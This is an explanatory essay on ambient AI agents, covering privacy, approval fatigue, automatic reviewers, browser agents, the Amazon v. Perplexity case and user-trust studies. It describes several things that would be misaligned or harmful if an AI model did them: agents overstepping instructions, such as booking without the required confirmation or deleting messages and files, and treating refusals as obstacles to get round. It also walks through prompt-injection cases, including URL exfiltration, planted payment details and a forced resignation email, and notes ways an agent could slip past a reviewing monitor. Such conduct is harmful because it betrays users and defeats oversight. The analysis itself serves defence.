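Combining facts can reveal more than any one of them does alone. Suppose the baker's bank warns her about an overdraft, her supplier announces a price rise, and her landlord asks whether she will renew the lease. Each sender knows one of these things. A dot that reads all three emails can work out that the bakery may close, which she hasn't told anybody. If it then offers to look for cheaper premises, and an employee standing next to her sees the offer on her phone, the employee learns this too, even though the dot has changed nothing and sent nothing to anyone but its user.

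Yet people also want a dot to combine sources. Newton's dot helped complete a form for an insurance broker by finding the lease, researching city websites and checking budget documents. An agent that kept each source separate could not have done this. A reasonable compromise might be for the agent to combine sources freely for a task the user has set, and more sparingly when it is only looking for something to do.

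Reading can also send information out. To open a web page, a computer has to send the page's address to the site, and an address can contain other text. If an email contains a hidden instruction to open a certain address with the user's account number added at the end, an agent that follows it will send the number to the site's owner, even though it has only used a tool for reading pages. Software can block this by limiting which addresses an agent may open, but then the agent can't compare prices at a shop that isn't on the list. Even an innocent search for the price of a particular medicine gives the search company some information about the user.

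A planted instruction may also do damage later. While researching on Monday, a dot might find a false bank account number for the flour supplier and save it as an ordinary fact. When the baker approves the payment on Thursday, the dot fills in the number from its notes. The money goes to a thief even though the research was read-only and the baker approved the transfer.

Gemini Spark, Google's hosted agent, works with apps including Calendar, Drive, Docs and Google Maps. Google runs these apps and already has the data in them, whereas a dot that reads a Google calendar brings its contents to a second company. But storing a document is different from having an agent read it together with everything else, so Spark users have the same reason to worry about their data being combined. Google says in its FAQ that Spark runs on "Gemini 3.5 Flash and Antigravity", and it also uses the name Antigravity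 for its programming tools. Willison found this confusing and also looked for how Spark would handle prompt injection, which is more useful to know when deciding what to connect.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, announced on 2 December that OpenAI had agreed to voluntary monitoring of dots, using almost the same words as it had about Muse on 24 November. KBY Technologies' *ICO Says OpenAI Agreed to Voluntary Monitoring of Dots* warns that the scheme is less strict than it sounds. It presumably relies on OpenAI's cooperation because it is voluntary, though data protection law applies to the company either way.

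### People who approve without reading

The other half of the design relies on the user's attention, but people tend to accept requests with less thought as they pile up, which is called *approval fatigue*. Most of the evidence comes from programmers, whose agents have been asking permission the longest. David Gomes and Travis McPeak, who work on one such agent at Cursor, write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

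CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) reports on a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. The respondents were describing their own habits, and the survey doesn't show how often anything went wrong as a result. Programmers know what the commands mean, but a baker may not understand a message about "calendar write access".

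OpenAI has met the same problem among its own staff. Codex, its coding agent, normally works in a *sandbox*, a restricted area where it can edit a project's files and run commands but can't reach the internet. Anything beyond that used to need a person's approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the burden with 10,000 actions from use inside the company, 720 of which would have interrupted someone for approval. An automatic reviewer later judged 713 of the 720 acceptable. With about a hundred acceptable requests for each doubtful one, people would probably start approving them without checking.

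Some people avoid the questions by turning off the sandbox or writing broad exceptions. A sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command that began with "python", which covers nearly anything a computer can do. One person had permanently allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its safeguards off. A dot's user could be tempted to write similarly broad Custom Rules. After approving thirty replies to suppliers, the baker might well write "always answer suppliers", which would also let the dot reply to a supplier who wants to raise his prices.

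Horvitz's arithmetic shows how quickly inattention spoils a gate. The earlier calculation for sending a reply assumed that the baker answers every question correctly. Suppose that she reads only a fraction *r* of the questions and approves the rest unread. Asking is then worth

*p* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*L* − *c*

because an unwanted reply now goes out whenever she isn't reading. Keep *L* at 9 and *c*, the burden of a question, at 0.1. The range of probabilities in which the agent should ask, which ran from 0.1 to about 0.99, shrinks to between 0.89 and 0.94 if she reads one question in five. Below 0.89 the agent should keep quiet, because she would probably wave through a reply she doesn't want. Above 0.94 it might as well send the reply, because her answer adds so little.

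So once its user has stopped reading its questions, an agent can't safely settle its doubts by asking. It would do better to ask rarely, and to leave a draft when it is unsure. Wallet's checks look good by this standard, because purchases are fairly infrequent and the user sees an item and a price, which anyone can judge. But a fingerprint proves that she was there, not that she was paying attention, and many people unlock their phones that way dozens of times a day. Wallet also limits the damage from a careless approval. The payment network issues substitute card details, so neither the dot nor the shop sees the real number, and the user keeps her card's usual protection in disputes.

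### Letting a second model decide

OpenAI addressed this for programmers by handing most approvals to another AI system. When Codex wants to do something outside its sandbox, a separate agent considers what the user asked for, the company's security policy and the likely effect, then approves or refuses. Trębacz and colleagues argue that this agent should judge better than the one doing the work, which is under pressure to finish and may treat a refusal as an obstacle to get round. The reviewer gives reasons when it refuses, and in more than half of those cases Codex then finds an acceptable way to continue. In the illustration with 10,000 actions, the reviewer refused seven, Codex found a safer route for four, and a person had to deal with the other three.

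| What OpenAI tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests that users had approved | Approved 99.1% |
| Invented cases of an agent overstepping its task | Refused 90.3% |
| Invented prompt injections of three serious kinds | Refused 99.3% |

The first figure is a limited measure of the reviewer's accuracy. OpenAI built the reviewer because users approve things they don't understand, yet it measured the reviewer against users' decisions. Some of the 0.9% that the reviewer refused may have been real mistakes that users had approved, and it may have repeated other mistakes they made.

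The second figure matters most for ambient agents, which can easily overstep without any attacker being involved. The reviewer missed nearly one case in ten, covering things like unintended data transfers and operations that nobody can undo. (On prompt injection, the rate also falls to 90.2% when the test includes deletions and tampering, though OpenAI considers most of the extra misses too minor to block.)

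Suppose an agent makes 100,000 requests and oversteps in 100 of them. If the test results carry over to real use, the reviewer stops about 90 of those 100 and also refuses about 900 harmless requests, so only one refusal in eleven is justified. A human colleague would find that very frustrating, but it hinders Codex little when it can find another route. A person who reads one request in five would stop about 20 of the 100. The reviewer does far better than someone who has stopped paying attention, but somewhat worse than someone who reads and understands every request, which perhaps nobody does.

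OpenAI's testers also misled it into approving commands, and the company doesn't present it as a guarantee. It checks only requests to leave the sandbox, so a model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox or make a harmful request look routine.

These results may not carry over to errands. Most actions Codex requests are harmless, but everyday tasks go wrong much more often. 凤凰网科技 reports that on ShellBench, a test built from more than ten million anonymised real interactions, the most advanced models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed more than a third of the time. A reviewer that approved 99% of a dot's proposals would approve a lot of poor work.

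The kinds of mistake differ too. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer is meant to stop an agent from sending secrets to untrusted places, hunting for passwords, weakening security or destroying things. Accepting the supplier's new time on Friday at three is none of these, so a reviewer with that policy would have no reason to object. Paying his invoice might look just as harmless, since on paper the baker owes him the money. An automatic reviewer could still help her by handling the hundred routine requests, so that she has the patience to read the one about the invoice, but it would have to recognise which question only she can answer. OpenAI makes one such exception in Codex, where requests to operate another app on the computer still go straight to the user.

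## Browser agents: whose permission counts

A dot needs its user's approval before it signs in to a website with a stored login. An agent inside the user's web browser often doesn't need to log in, because the user is already signed in. When the baker signs in to her bank, the bank's website stores a small file called a *cookie* in her browser, and the browser sends it back on later visits to show that she is the same customer. If an agent clicks on something in that browser, the bank receives the same cookie and can't easily tell the agent's click from hers.

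Browsers normally keep websites apart, so code on a recipe blog in one tab can't read the bank statement in the next. But a person can read both, and so can an agent that operates the browser as a person would. If the baker has her email, her bank, a supplier's shop and a stranger's blog open, the agent may be able to read all four and act as her in the first three. Its access then depends on where she is signed in, which may have little to do with what she authorised it to do.

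### Four agents in the browser

Perplexity, an AI search company, released Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant, in July 2025, and OpenAI released its own, ChatGPT Atlas, that October. Google instead built its agent, Gemini, into Chrome, and Anthropic released its agent as an extension called Claude in Chrome. Companies change these products often, so the dates below show when each company introduced the functions described.

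| Agent | What it sees without a request | What it can do in the background | When it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet (October 2025) | Generally nothing until the user calls on the assistant | Several tasks at once, for subscribers to the top plan | Before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or placing an order |
| ChatGPT Atlas (October 2025) | Pages the user visits, if she has turned on "browser memories" | Tasks with many steps, in its own tabs | Before purchases; on bank sites it also pauses unless she is watching |
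| Claude in Chrome (December 2025) | Nothing, unless a scheduled task is running | Tasks in other tabs, and tasks that repeat daily, weekly or monthly | On new sites, and before purchases, posts or sharing personal data |
| Gemini in Chrome (January 2026) | Generally nothing until the user opens it | "Auto browse" tasks in a separate tab | Before purchases and posts, and before using a saved password |

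All four are mainly assistants that act when asked. Claude's scheduled tasks come closest to ambient work, since a timer can start them while the user is doing something else. Atlas's memories are a form of monitoring, because the browser keeps facts from pages the user opened for other reasons.

Atlas's pause on bank sites is the most unusual of these safeguards. Most approval gates check that the user agreed to an action, but this one checks that she is watching, so the agent can't do anything in her bank account while she is asleep. The rule would be too strict for checking the price of flour, but when money is involved it ensures that someone is watching, which ambient agents otherwise lack.

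### When a message can start the agent

Browser agents are open to prompt injection because, like the OpenClaw agents, they can't reliably tell their user's request from a stranger's text. In August 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, planted a comment on a discussion page and asked Comet's assistant to summarise the page. The assistant followed the instructions in the comment and gave away the user's login code.

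An agent working in a signed-in browser can read private data, take in text from strangers, and send information out, a dangerous combination that Willison calls the "lethal trifecta."

If an assistant runs only when asked, an attacker has to wait until the user directs it to the planted text. If an incoming message can start a run, the attacker can trigger one by sending a message, without the user doing anything. The attacker can also choose when to attack and try again after a failure.

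Suppose each planted message has a 1% chance of working, and an attacker sends the baker 100 of them. If she asks an invoked assistant about five, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. If an ambient agent processes all 100, the chance rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. These figures assume the attempts are independent. The real chance could be lower if a filter that catches the first message also catches the others, or higher if the attacker learns from each failure. The attacker can also send one message to 100,000 people's agents and expect it to work on about 1,000 of them.

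Published success rates for attacks on browser agents have fallen considerably, though most come from the companies that sell the agents. In August 2025 Anthropic tried 123 attacks of 29 kinds on its Chrome extension. They worked 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, an email contained instructions to delete the user's messages as a security measure, and Claude deleted them without asking. By November 2025 Anthropic had reduced the rate to about 1% for its Opus 4.5 model, against an attacker that combined several techniques, but the company still considered this a meaningful risk. Opus 4.5 is now several generations old, so current models probably do better on the same attacks, but attackers will have developed new ones.

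OpenAI trained an AI system to attack the agent in its Atlas browser, then trained the agent to resist the attacks that worked. One attack the system found used an email in the user's inbox. The user asked only for an out-of-office reply, but the agent found the email, followed its instructions and sent her resignation to her boss. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely to ever be completely solved.

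Developers also try to limit what a deceived agent can do. Filters scan pages for suspicious text before the model reads them. Atlas can work signed out of the user's accounts, so that planted instructions can't make it misuse them. Google described two further defences for Chrome in December 2025. One limits the agent to websites relevant to the task. The other is a second model that checks each proposed action against the user's goal. This model never sees the web page, so text on the page can't deceive it directly.

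Both of Google's defences work best when the user has asked for something. If the baker asks for a cheaper mixer, a visit to her bank's transfer page is clearly out of place. If she has only told the agent to look for ways to help, nearly any website could be relevant, and the second model has almost nothing to check the action against. Ambient agents therefore give attackers more chances and weaken some of the best protection against attacks. An agent that starts without a request should probably be limited to fewer sites than one carrying out a request, even though its job is vaguer.

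### Amazon's case against Perplexity

These defences protect the user, but a site may object to an agent even when it does exactly what the user wants. Amazon asked Perplexity to stop using AI agents in Amazon's store about a year before suing. Perplexity agreed, then started again with Comet, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyers told Perplexity in a letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), to stop disguising Comet as Google Chrome and to identify its agents openly.

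Browsers identify themselves to websites with a short line of text called a *user-agent string*. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Perplexity declined to give its assistant a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November.

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal anti-hacking law that forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. It also relied on a similar Californian law. Amazon argued, in effect, that a customer may let Comet into her account, but the account is on Amazon's computers, so Amazon has to agree as well.

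A 2016 precedent supported this. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against Power Ventures, a company that had used Facebook members' accounts with their consent. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the case as holding that a platform can revoke a company's access even if users willingly shared their passwords, and that the company breaks the law if it carries on after a cease-and-desist letter.

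Perplexity argued broadly that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. On this view, if the baker may buy cake boxes on Amazon, the software she uses may buy them for her. Perplexity also argued more narrowly that it had never entered Amazon's computers. "The only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users of the Comet browser", the company said, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It also said that login details belong to the users and never reach its own servers, as MLex's *Perplexity AI says it never obtained Amazon’s data* (2025) reports.

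In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. She issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It barred Perplexity from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and required the company to destroy its copies of Amazon's data. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it on 17 March, the day it was due to start (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)).

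On 4 August three judges of the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction. The law applies to "whoever" gains access, which the judges took to mean a person or a company. "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person," they wrote (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). So they considered the customer, using Comet on her own computer, to be the one who had accessed Amazon, which distinguished the case from Power Ventures. The Californian claim failed for the same reason.

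The judges had another reason for caution, which was that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is also a criminal law. On Amazon's reading, a customer who shopped with an agent might be committing a crime. When a criminal law is unclear, American courts are supposed to prefer the reading that favours the accused. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court also thought an injunction "would impair consumer choice". Civil liberties groups including the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad interpretation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

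The court decided that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers in the sense of these two laws, so it didn't matter whether Perplexity had Amazon's permission. It did not decide that a user's permission is enough. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, asks where that leaves the customers. If they are the ones who accessed Amazon, Amazon may have claims against them. Suing its own customers would make little business sense, but Amazon could easily close their accounts.

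On 18 August Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (FindLaw (2026)), calling Comet "uniquely reckless". The court refused on 10 September. Amazon then filed an amended complaint, reported on 21 September, that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges (Constantin (2026), *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Perplexity denied in the appeal that it was the one accessing Amazon, and the judges limited their ruling to the evidence they had, so new evidence about what Perplexity's servers do could matter a good deal. So far Amazon has no injunction against Comet, Perplexity has no final judgment in its favour, and the appeals court has left the contract question open.

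### If nobody asked the agent to shop

*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns shopping that the user requested. The appeals court described what happens "when a Comet user directs the Assistant to locate an item" and observed that the assistant can't work wholly independently because it relies on the user's direction and on instructions from Perplexity's servers (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026)). An assistant that acted without the user's direction would rely only on the company's instructions.

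Suppose the baker's agent works out from old receipts that she is running low on cake boxes. At two in the morning, while she is asleep, it opens Amazon, where she is still signed in, and starts comparing prices. She has never mentioned boxes to it. If the agent is only a tool, somebody must have used it. The candidates are the baker and the company behind the agent, but neither knew it was shopping for boxes.

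Goldman's comments draw a comparison with Cablevision, a cable company that let customers record television programmes on machines it kept on its own premises. A court decided that the customers were making the copies, because they pressed the button. A customer who sets a machine to record a whole series also presses the button once, for episodes that nobody has made yet. By that logic, a baker who wrote "keep me stocked with boxes" has accessed Amazon each time her agent looks for boxes there. If she wrote only "look for ways to help", her instruction is much vaguer, and a court might reasonably say that the company behind the agent chose to go to Amazon.

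Goldman also cites a 2007 case that supports the opposite conclusion. RMG supplied software that ticket brokers used to grab scarce tickets, and it seems to have kept helping them as they used it. Ticketmaster sued RMG itself and won. Goldman expects courts to look more closely at how much a provider does for its users, and to treat the provider as the one acting beyond some point that is not yet clear. A company whose software chooses when, where and what to buy is surely closer to that point than one whose software carries out a typed request.

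The word "intentionally" in the hacking law makes this even harder. A woman who doesn't know that her agent is visiting Amazon can hardly intend the visit. The company may intend its agents to visit shops in general without intending this particular visit. Perhaps nobody in the example has broken the law, even if Amazon has explicitly forbidden such visits.

Comet also runs on the customer's own computer, which helped the court see her as the one who accessed the site. Muse and dots run in their companies' data centres, which gives a shop a better argument against Meta than Amazon had against Perplexity. But location may not decide the matter, since Cablevision's machines were also on the company's premises.

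Ambient agents could also visit a shop's site far more often than people do. A person might look for cake boxes twice a month, while an agent that checks the price every half hour makes 1,440 visits in a 30-day month, perhaps without buying anything. A shop could accept agents that customers send and refuse those that come on their own without contradicting itself, if it could tell them apart. Who should pay for boxes that the baker didn't want is a separate question for liability law.

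### Amazon and JPMorgan turn agents away

Amazon started blocking Muse from its store on the evening of 20 September 2026, twelve days after the agent's launch, without waiting for the courts. Meta had refused a request to remove Amazon from Muse. People who sent Muse shopping saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was breaking the conditions of use they had accepted as customers.

According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Meta had never said that Muse would use the store, that Muse doesn't identify itself, and that it seems to capture and store customers' login details. Amazon also accused it of scraping account data and bypassing the personalised parts of the shopping pages. Meta had said at the launch that passwords go into secure storage, where Muse can use them but can't see them. That answers only part of the complaint, because Meta still holds the passwords.

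Amazon compares Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Perplexity describes an agent as having its user's permissions, which makes it more like a friend who picks up some shopping and doesn't need the shop's consent. Muse resembles both. Like the friend, it acts for one customer at a time, but a single company runs it for millions of customers and could steer them all to another shop.

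JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, announced on 13 October that it was blocking outside agents that obtain customers' login details and use them to enter accounts. "You don't want rogue agents," its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors (Hong, 2026). The bank still supports *open banking*, in which a customer authorises it to share particular information and nobody else needs her password. Muse offers a similar connection through the financial technology company Plaid, for viewing balances, transactions and investments.

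The bank's distinction is sensible. A password would let an agent empty the account, while an open banking connection can be limited to reading.

The evidence of actual harm is weaker. Axios reported that some agents had reached bank customers' accounts and appeared to go beyond their instructions, but Reuters couldn't immediately verify this (EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026)). Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* refers to agents acting "in breach of policy", but an agent can break a bank's policy while doing what the customer asked. Hong also cites a Cloud Security Alliance note on a crime campaign in which three AI agents allegedly helped to breach at least 27 organisations. Those agents worked for thieves, so the case is weak evidence of how a customer's own agent behaves, but it gives banks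 a reason to distrust any agent that logs in with a password and doesn't identify itself.

Critics suspect that large companies also block agents to protect their business. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to promote its own shopping assistants and "bombard" customers with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). SiliconANGLE pointed out that Amazon could lose tens of billions of dollars in advertising revenue if people stopped looking at its pages.

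The objection is stronger against Amazon than against JPMorgan. An agent that skips sponsored products hurts Amazon's revenue but may help the baker, who wants plain boxes at a low price. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents. Muse's particular faults make a poor explanation for such a general ban. Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is reasonable, but an agent that complies is easy to block, and Amazon wants the right to block agents however they behave. JPMorgan at least leaves customers another way to share their data. The security worries may still be justified, even if a company also profits from acting on them.

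Some companies admit other companies' agents but restrict what they can do. In August the German bank Scalable Capital opened its investment platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Customers can have these assistants analyse their investments and place trades, but customers have to approve each trade, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money. These restrictions limit the damage from a planted instruction or a misunderstanding.

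Meta is working with Sierra, which makes AI systems for customer service, on a common protocol called Poppy, which is meant to let a personal agent identify itself to a company and get its customer's permission for a task. That would address Amazon's complaint about secrecy, though Amazon could still refuse the agent. For ambient agents, the most useful information such a protocol could give a bank, for example, is whether the customer asked for a transfer, approved it when the agent proposed it, or only switched the agent on three months ago. The bank could then accept the first two kinds of permission and call the customer about the third.

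## Experiments on timing, trust and blame

If a bank rang the baker about a transfer her agent had started, her answer would depend on what she thought the agent was allowed to do. Researchers call her idea of what the agent sees, remembers and may do her *mental model* of it. People use such models to predict what software will do, and a wrong one can do damage. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a research workshop description, gives the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent can't read files listed in .gitignore. That list only controls which files the version-control program Git leaves out of its records, so the agent may still read them and send sensitive data to another company.

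### What users think the agent can do

With an assistant that acts only when asked, the user can test her mental model of it with every request. The baker asks it to move Thursday's meeting, expects the calendar entry to change, and sees whether it does. If the reply also mentions the price rise, she learns that the assistant read the whole email.

An ambient agent gives her far fewer of these tests, because many of its runs end without a message. She can't tell when a run began, which email started it, or whether one is going on now. The agent could read her private mail for a month before mentioning any of it, and she would be surprised only then, as Muse's users were.

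Coding agents offer the best-documented cases of users getting this wrong. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 public incidents in which an agent from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google did not behave as its user expected. When people let an agent proceed, they rely on a boundary that Yan calls the "perceived control contract". Yan sorted the incidents by how that boundary failed.

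| What went wrong | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A control worked, but the user couldn't see what it covered | 17 | Safety rules for a folder loaded only when the agent opened files with one particular tool |
| The user didn't know the software could do something | 5 | A background feature woke a display 42 times in one night |
| The user treated a written instruction as an enforced rule | 5 | An agent told to show old files before deleting them removed thousands of current notes |
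| A control that the user understood correctly failed | 3 | A schedule limited to 17 runs started 116, by the user's own count |

More reliable controls would have prevented only the last three. No report described anyone noticing a problem before the action began, and in 16 incidents the user noticed only after the damage. Afterwards, several people stopped relying on instructions and set up checks they could inspect, such as a program that examines each change before an agent makes it.

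Yan chose well-documented incidents and classified them alone, so the counts don't show how common each failure is. Most of these users were experienced programmers who could read logs and sometimes the agent's source code. People without that experience seem unlikely to do better, though Yan presents this only as a hypothesis.

### Help that programmers hadn't asked for

Most controlled studies of unrequested help also involve programmers. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025) had 18 people complete a small Python project with each of three versions of an AI assistant. The first version responded only to prompts and to comments in the code. The second also offered help at moments that seemed suitable, such as just after the user ran the program. The third added a cursor that showed where the AI was working, and kept conversations beside the relevant code.

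| Average result | Only when prompted | Unprompted | Unprompted, with visible cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to interpret a response | 34.5 seconds | 19.8 seconds | 18.7 seconds |
| Sense of disruption, from 1 to 7 | 1.56 | 4.61 | 3.78 |
| Awareness of what the AI was doing, from 1 to 7 | 6.56 | 4.17 | 5.44 |

People took about 15 seconds less to interpret unprompted help, but they didn't finish their projects any faster. The time saved per message may be partly because the messages were easier, since many unprompted ones only acknowledged a finished piece of code and asked whether the user needed more help. The cursor seems to have helped people follow the AI, but the difference in disruption between the two unprompted versions could easily be due to chance.

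Of 398 unprompted interventions, 212 led the user to engage, 48 disrupted the work and 138 got no response. By Horvitz's rule, the interventions were worthwhile overall unless one disruption did more harm than four useful interventions did good. Most people welcomed help while debugging and disliked it while writing code that needed concentration. Some also felt they had lost control of the code or no longer understood it. One said, "The more proactivity there was, the less ownership I felt." These self-reports don't measure how well people understood the code.

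*Need Help?* (2024), a larger experiment, found a clearer improvement in people's work. It had 65 students program for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive ones. All three proactive versions raised the share of tests that the students' code passed, two of them by about 12% and the third by 18%. Between 80% and 90% of students preferred the two calmer versions to ordinary chat, but only 47% preferred the persistent version, which waited 5 seconds between suggestions instead of 20 and showed up to five at once instead of three. The persistent version still improved students' results about as much as one of the calmer versions did.

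However, the ordinary chat assistant couldn't see the students' code, while the proactive ones could. One student called the ordinary assistant "pretty useless" because it lacked context. So some or even most of the gain may come from access to the code rather than from offering help unasked.

Neither experiment took place during people's normal work. But for *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) observed 15 professional developers working on their own projects for five days, and recorded 229 unprompted interventions. The developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that came just after a *commit*, when a programmer saves a finished piece of work. They dismissed 62% of those that came after they had rejected one of the AI's edits. They took an average of 45.4 seconds to interpret well-timed suggestions, compared with 101.4 seconds for help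 they had requested, though people may request help mainly with harder problems.

Commits are easy to detect, but pauses are ambiguous. In *Proactive VA*, Zhao, Shu and colleagues (2025) watched ten postgraduates use an unfamiliar data-analysis system. Long pauses often meant that someone was confused, so the researchers used pauses as a cue to offer help. But Pu and colleagues found that programmers who stopped typing were often thinking hard and wanted to be left alone. The baker's silence towards her supplier is just as ambiguous.

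All the participants were at their screens, and most of the help was suggestions they could ignore. The studies are good evidence about interruptions, but they can't show what happens when an agent accepts a meeting while its user is at dinner.

### Three aims and a simulated week

Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, come closer to ambient use. They give such agents three aims:

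- *Task capability* is the ability to anticipate relevant needs and do useful work on them correctly.
- *Temporal allocation* is the ability to spread computing over time according to what resources are free and when the user needs the results.
- *Trust* is how far the user is confident in the agent and willing to rely on it.

They combine the three in a weighted score:

score = *w*₁ × capability + *w*₂ × timing + *w*₃ × trust

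The weights are positive and add up to 1. They make the trade-offs explicit, but they also let a high capability score offset a low trust score. With equal weights, an agent that scores 0.9 for capability, 0.6 for timing and 0.3 for trust ties with one that scores 0.6 on all three. A user who had insisted on approving every booking would probably prefer the second.

Proactivity-Gym tests agents in ten scenarios, each lasting seven to ten simulated days. Events arrive over those days, the agent works with simulated tools, and another AI model plays the user. Each scenario has three versions of the user, which differ in whether the agent should prepare material quietly, suggest an action or carry it out. In some cases the agent should do nothing because the need has passed.

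The capability score runs from 0 to 100 and covers both explicit requests and needs the agent has to infer. The timing score is the percentage of cases in which the agent puts urgent work first and postpones work that competes with it. The two measures of trust are how often the agent goes exactly as far as its user wants and a rating from 1 to 5 by two AI judges.

Oh and colleagues tested 23 combinations of nine models and three *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools. Claude Opus 5 had the best average capability score, 65.1, but it got the timing right only 51.7% of the time and went as far as the user wanted 52.4% of the time. Every other model scored below 20% on timing. More reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's capability score from 50.0 to 58.9, but its trust scores levelled off. Greater capability alone did not reliably bring better judgment about when to stop and ask,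 though stronger models released since may do better.

The harness also affected the results. When Oh and colleagues moved Opus 5 from Claude Code to OpenClaw, its timing score rose by 21.1%, but it matched the user's wishes slightly less often. A deployer can therefore change how readily an agent acts by changing the harness and keeping the same model.

### AI judges confuse capability with trust

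The AI judges' trust ratings correlated closely with capability (0.70, where 1 is a perfect match). Capability correlated less closely (0.34) with whether the agent went as far as the user wanted. The judges seem to have trusted agents that did good work, even when those agents overstepped.

Oh and colleagues also point out that Opus 5 scored 4.72 out of 5 for being understandable and 4.60 for technical competence, even though it respected the user's wishes only about half the time. This is weaker evidence than the correlations, because an agent can be clear and competent while doing something its user told it not to do. Still, a developer who relied on such ratings to choose or train an agent could end up rewarding agents that are skilful but disobey their users.

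Oh and colleagues asked 30 students and professionals to read accounts of agents at work, including four logs of a simulated week, and their reactions differed. In one log, a user taking a language class tells the agent to get confirmation before it adds any review session. The agent asks first on the second day, but on the fourth it books a session without asking and reports exactly what it did. The session fits the calendar and causes no other trouble.

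After an overstep like that, readers' trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale. When the agent went back to asking, trust rose by only 1.27 points, about two thirds of the loss. In one sequence, trust began at 4.43 and recovered only to 3.43, though readers considered the agent's last action entirely appropriate. The readers and the AI judges rated different material, so their ratings can't be compared directly.

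Only 26.7% of the readers accepted correct help that competed with what the user was doing, but 97.8% accepted help prepared overnight while the user was away, even if it needed correcting in the morning. This supports letting an agent draft a reply to the supplier overnight, but not letting it send one.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) also found that people became significantly less willing to give an agent access after it made a mistake, though a mistake can have that effect only if the user finds out about it.

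### What people say and what they do

The 30 readers described how they would feel about somebody else's agent. In another small study, *ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant for smart glasses that continuously senses the wearer's surroundings, and 85% of 20 participants were satisfied and willing to use it daily. Neither result shows how people behave after a month with an agent, when the novelty has worn off.

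Usage records show that people hand over more control as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code, its coding agent, let the agent work without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, the figure passed 40% among people with about 750 sessions. Those experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) interprets this as oversight changing form with experience rather than disappearing. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives less weight to the rise in interruptions, and also attributes the trend towards autonomy to more ambitious tasks and a better product.

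People who dislike an agent rarely reach their 750th session, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start. Interrupting an agent also requires being there while it works. A programmer who stops approving each step can watch the screen and step in, but a baker who stops approving an overnight agent's steps isn't there to interrupt it.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) avoids part of the first problem by following the same people over time. Reviewers' approval rate for code written by AI agents was 14.5 percentage points higher in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth. The code changes stayed about the same size, and approval of human-written code fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall. Some may have learned which agents to trust, and others may have stopped looking closely, but we can't tell which from the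 approvals alone.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated clicks on "allow" as a sign that the user wants the agent to decide in future. Users may click out of habit or fatigue, or because they need to get on with the job. An agent that learned from such clicks could treat a tired user's careless approvals as standing permission.

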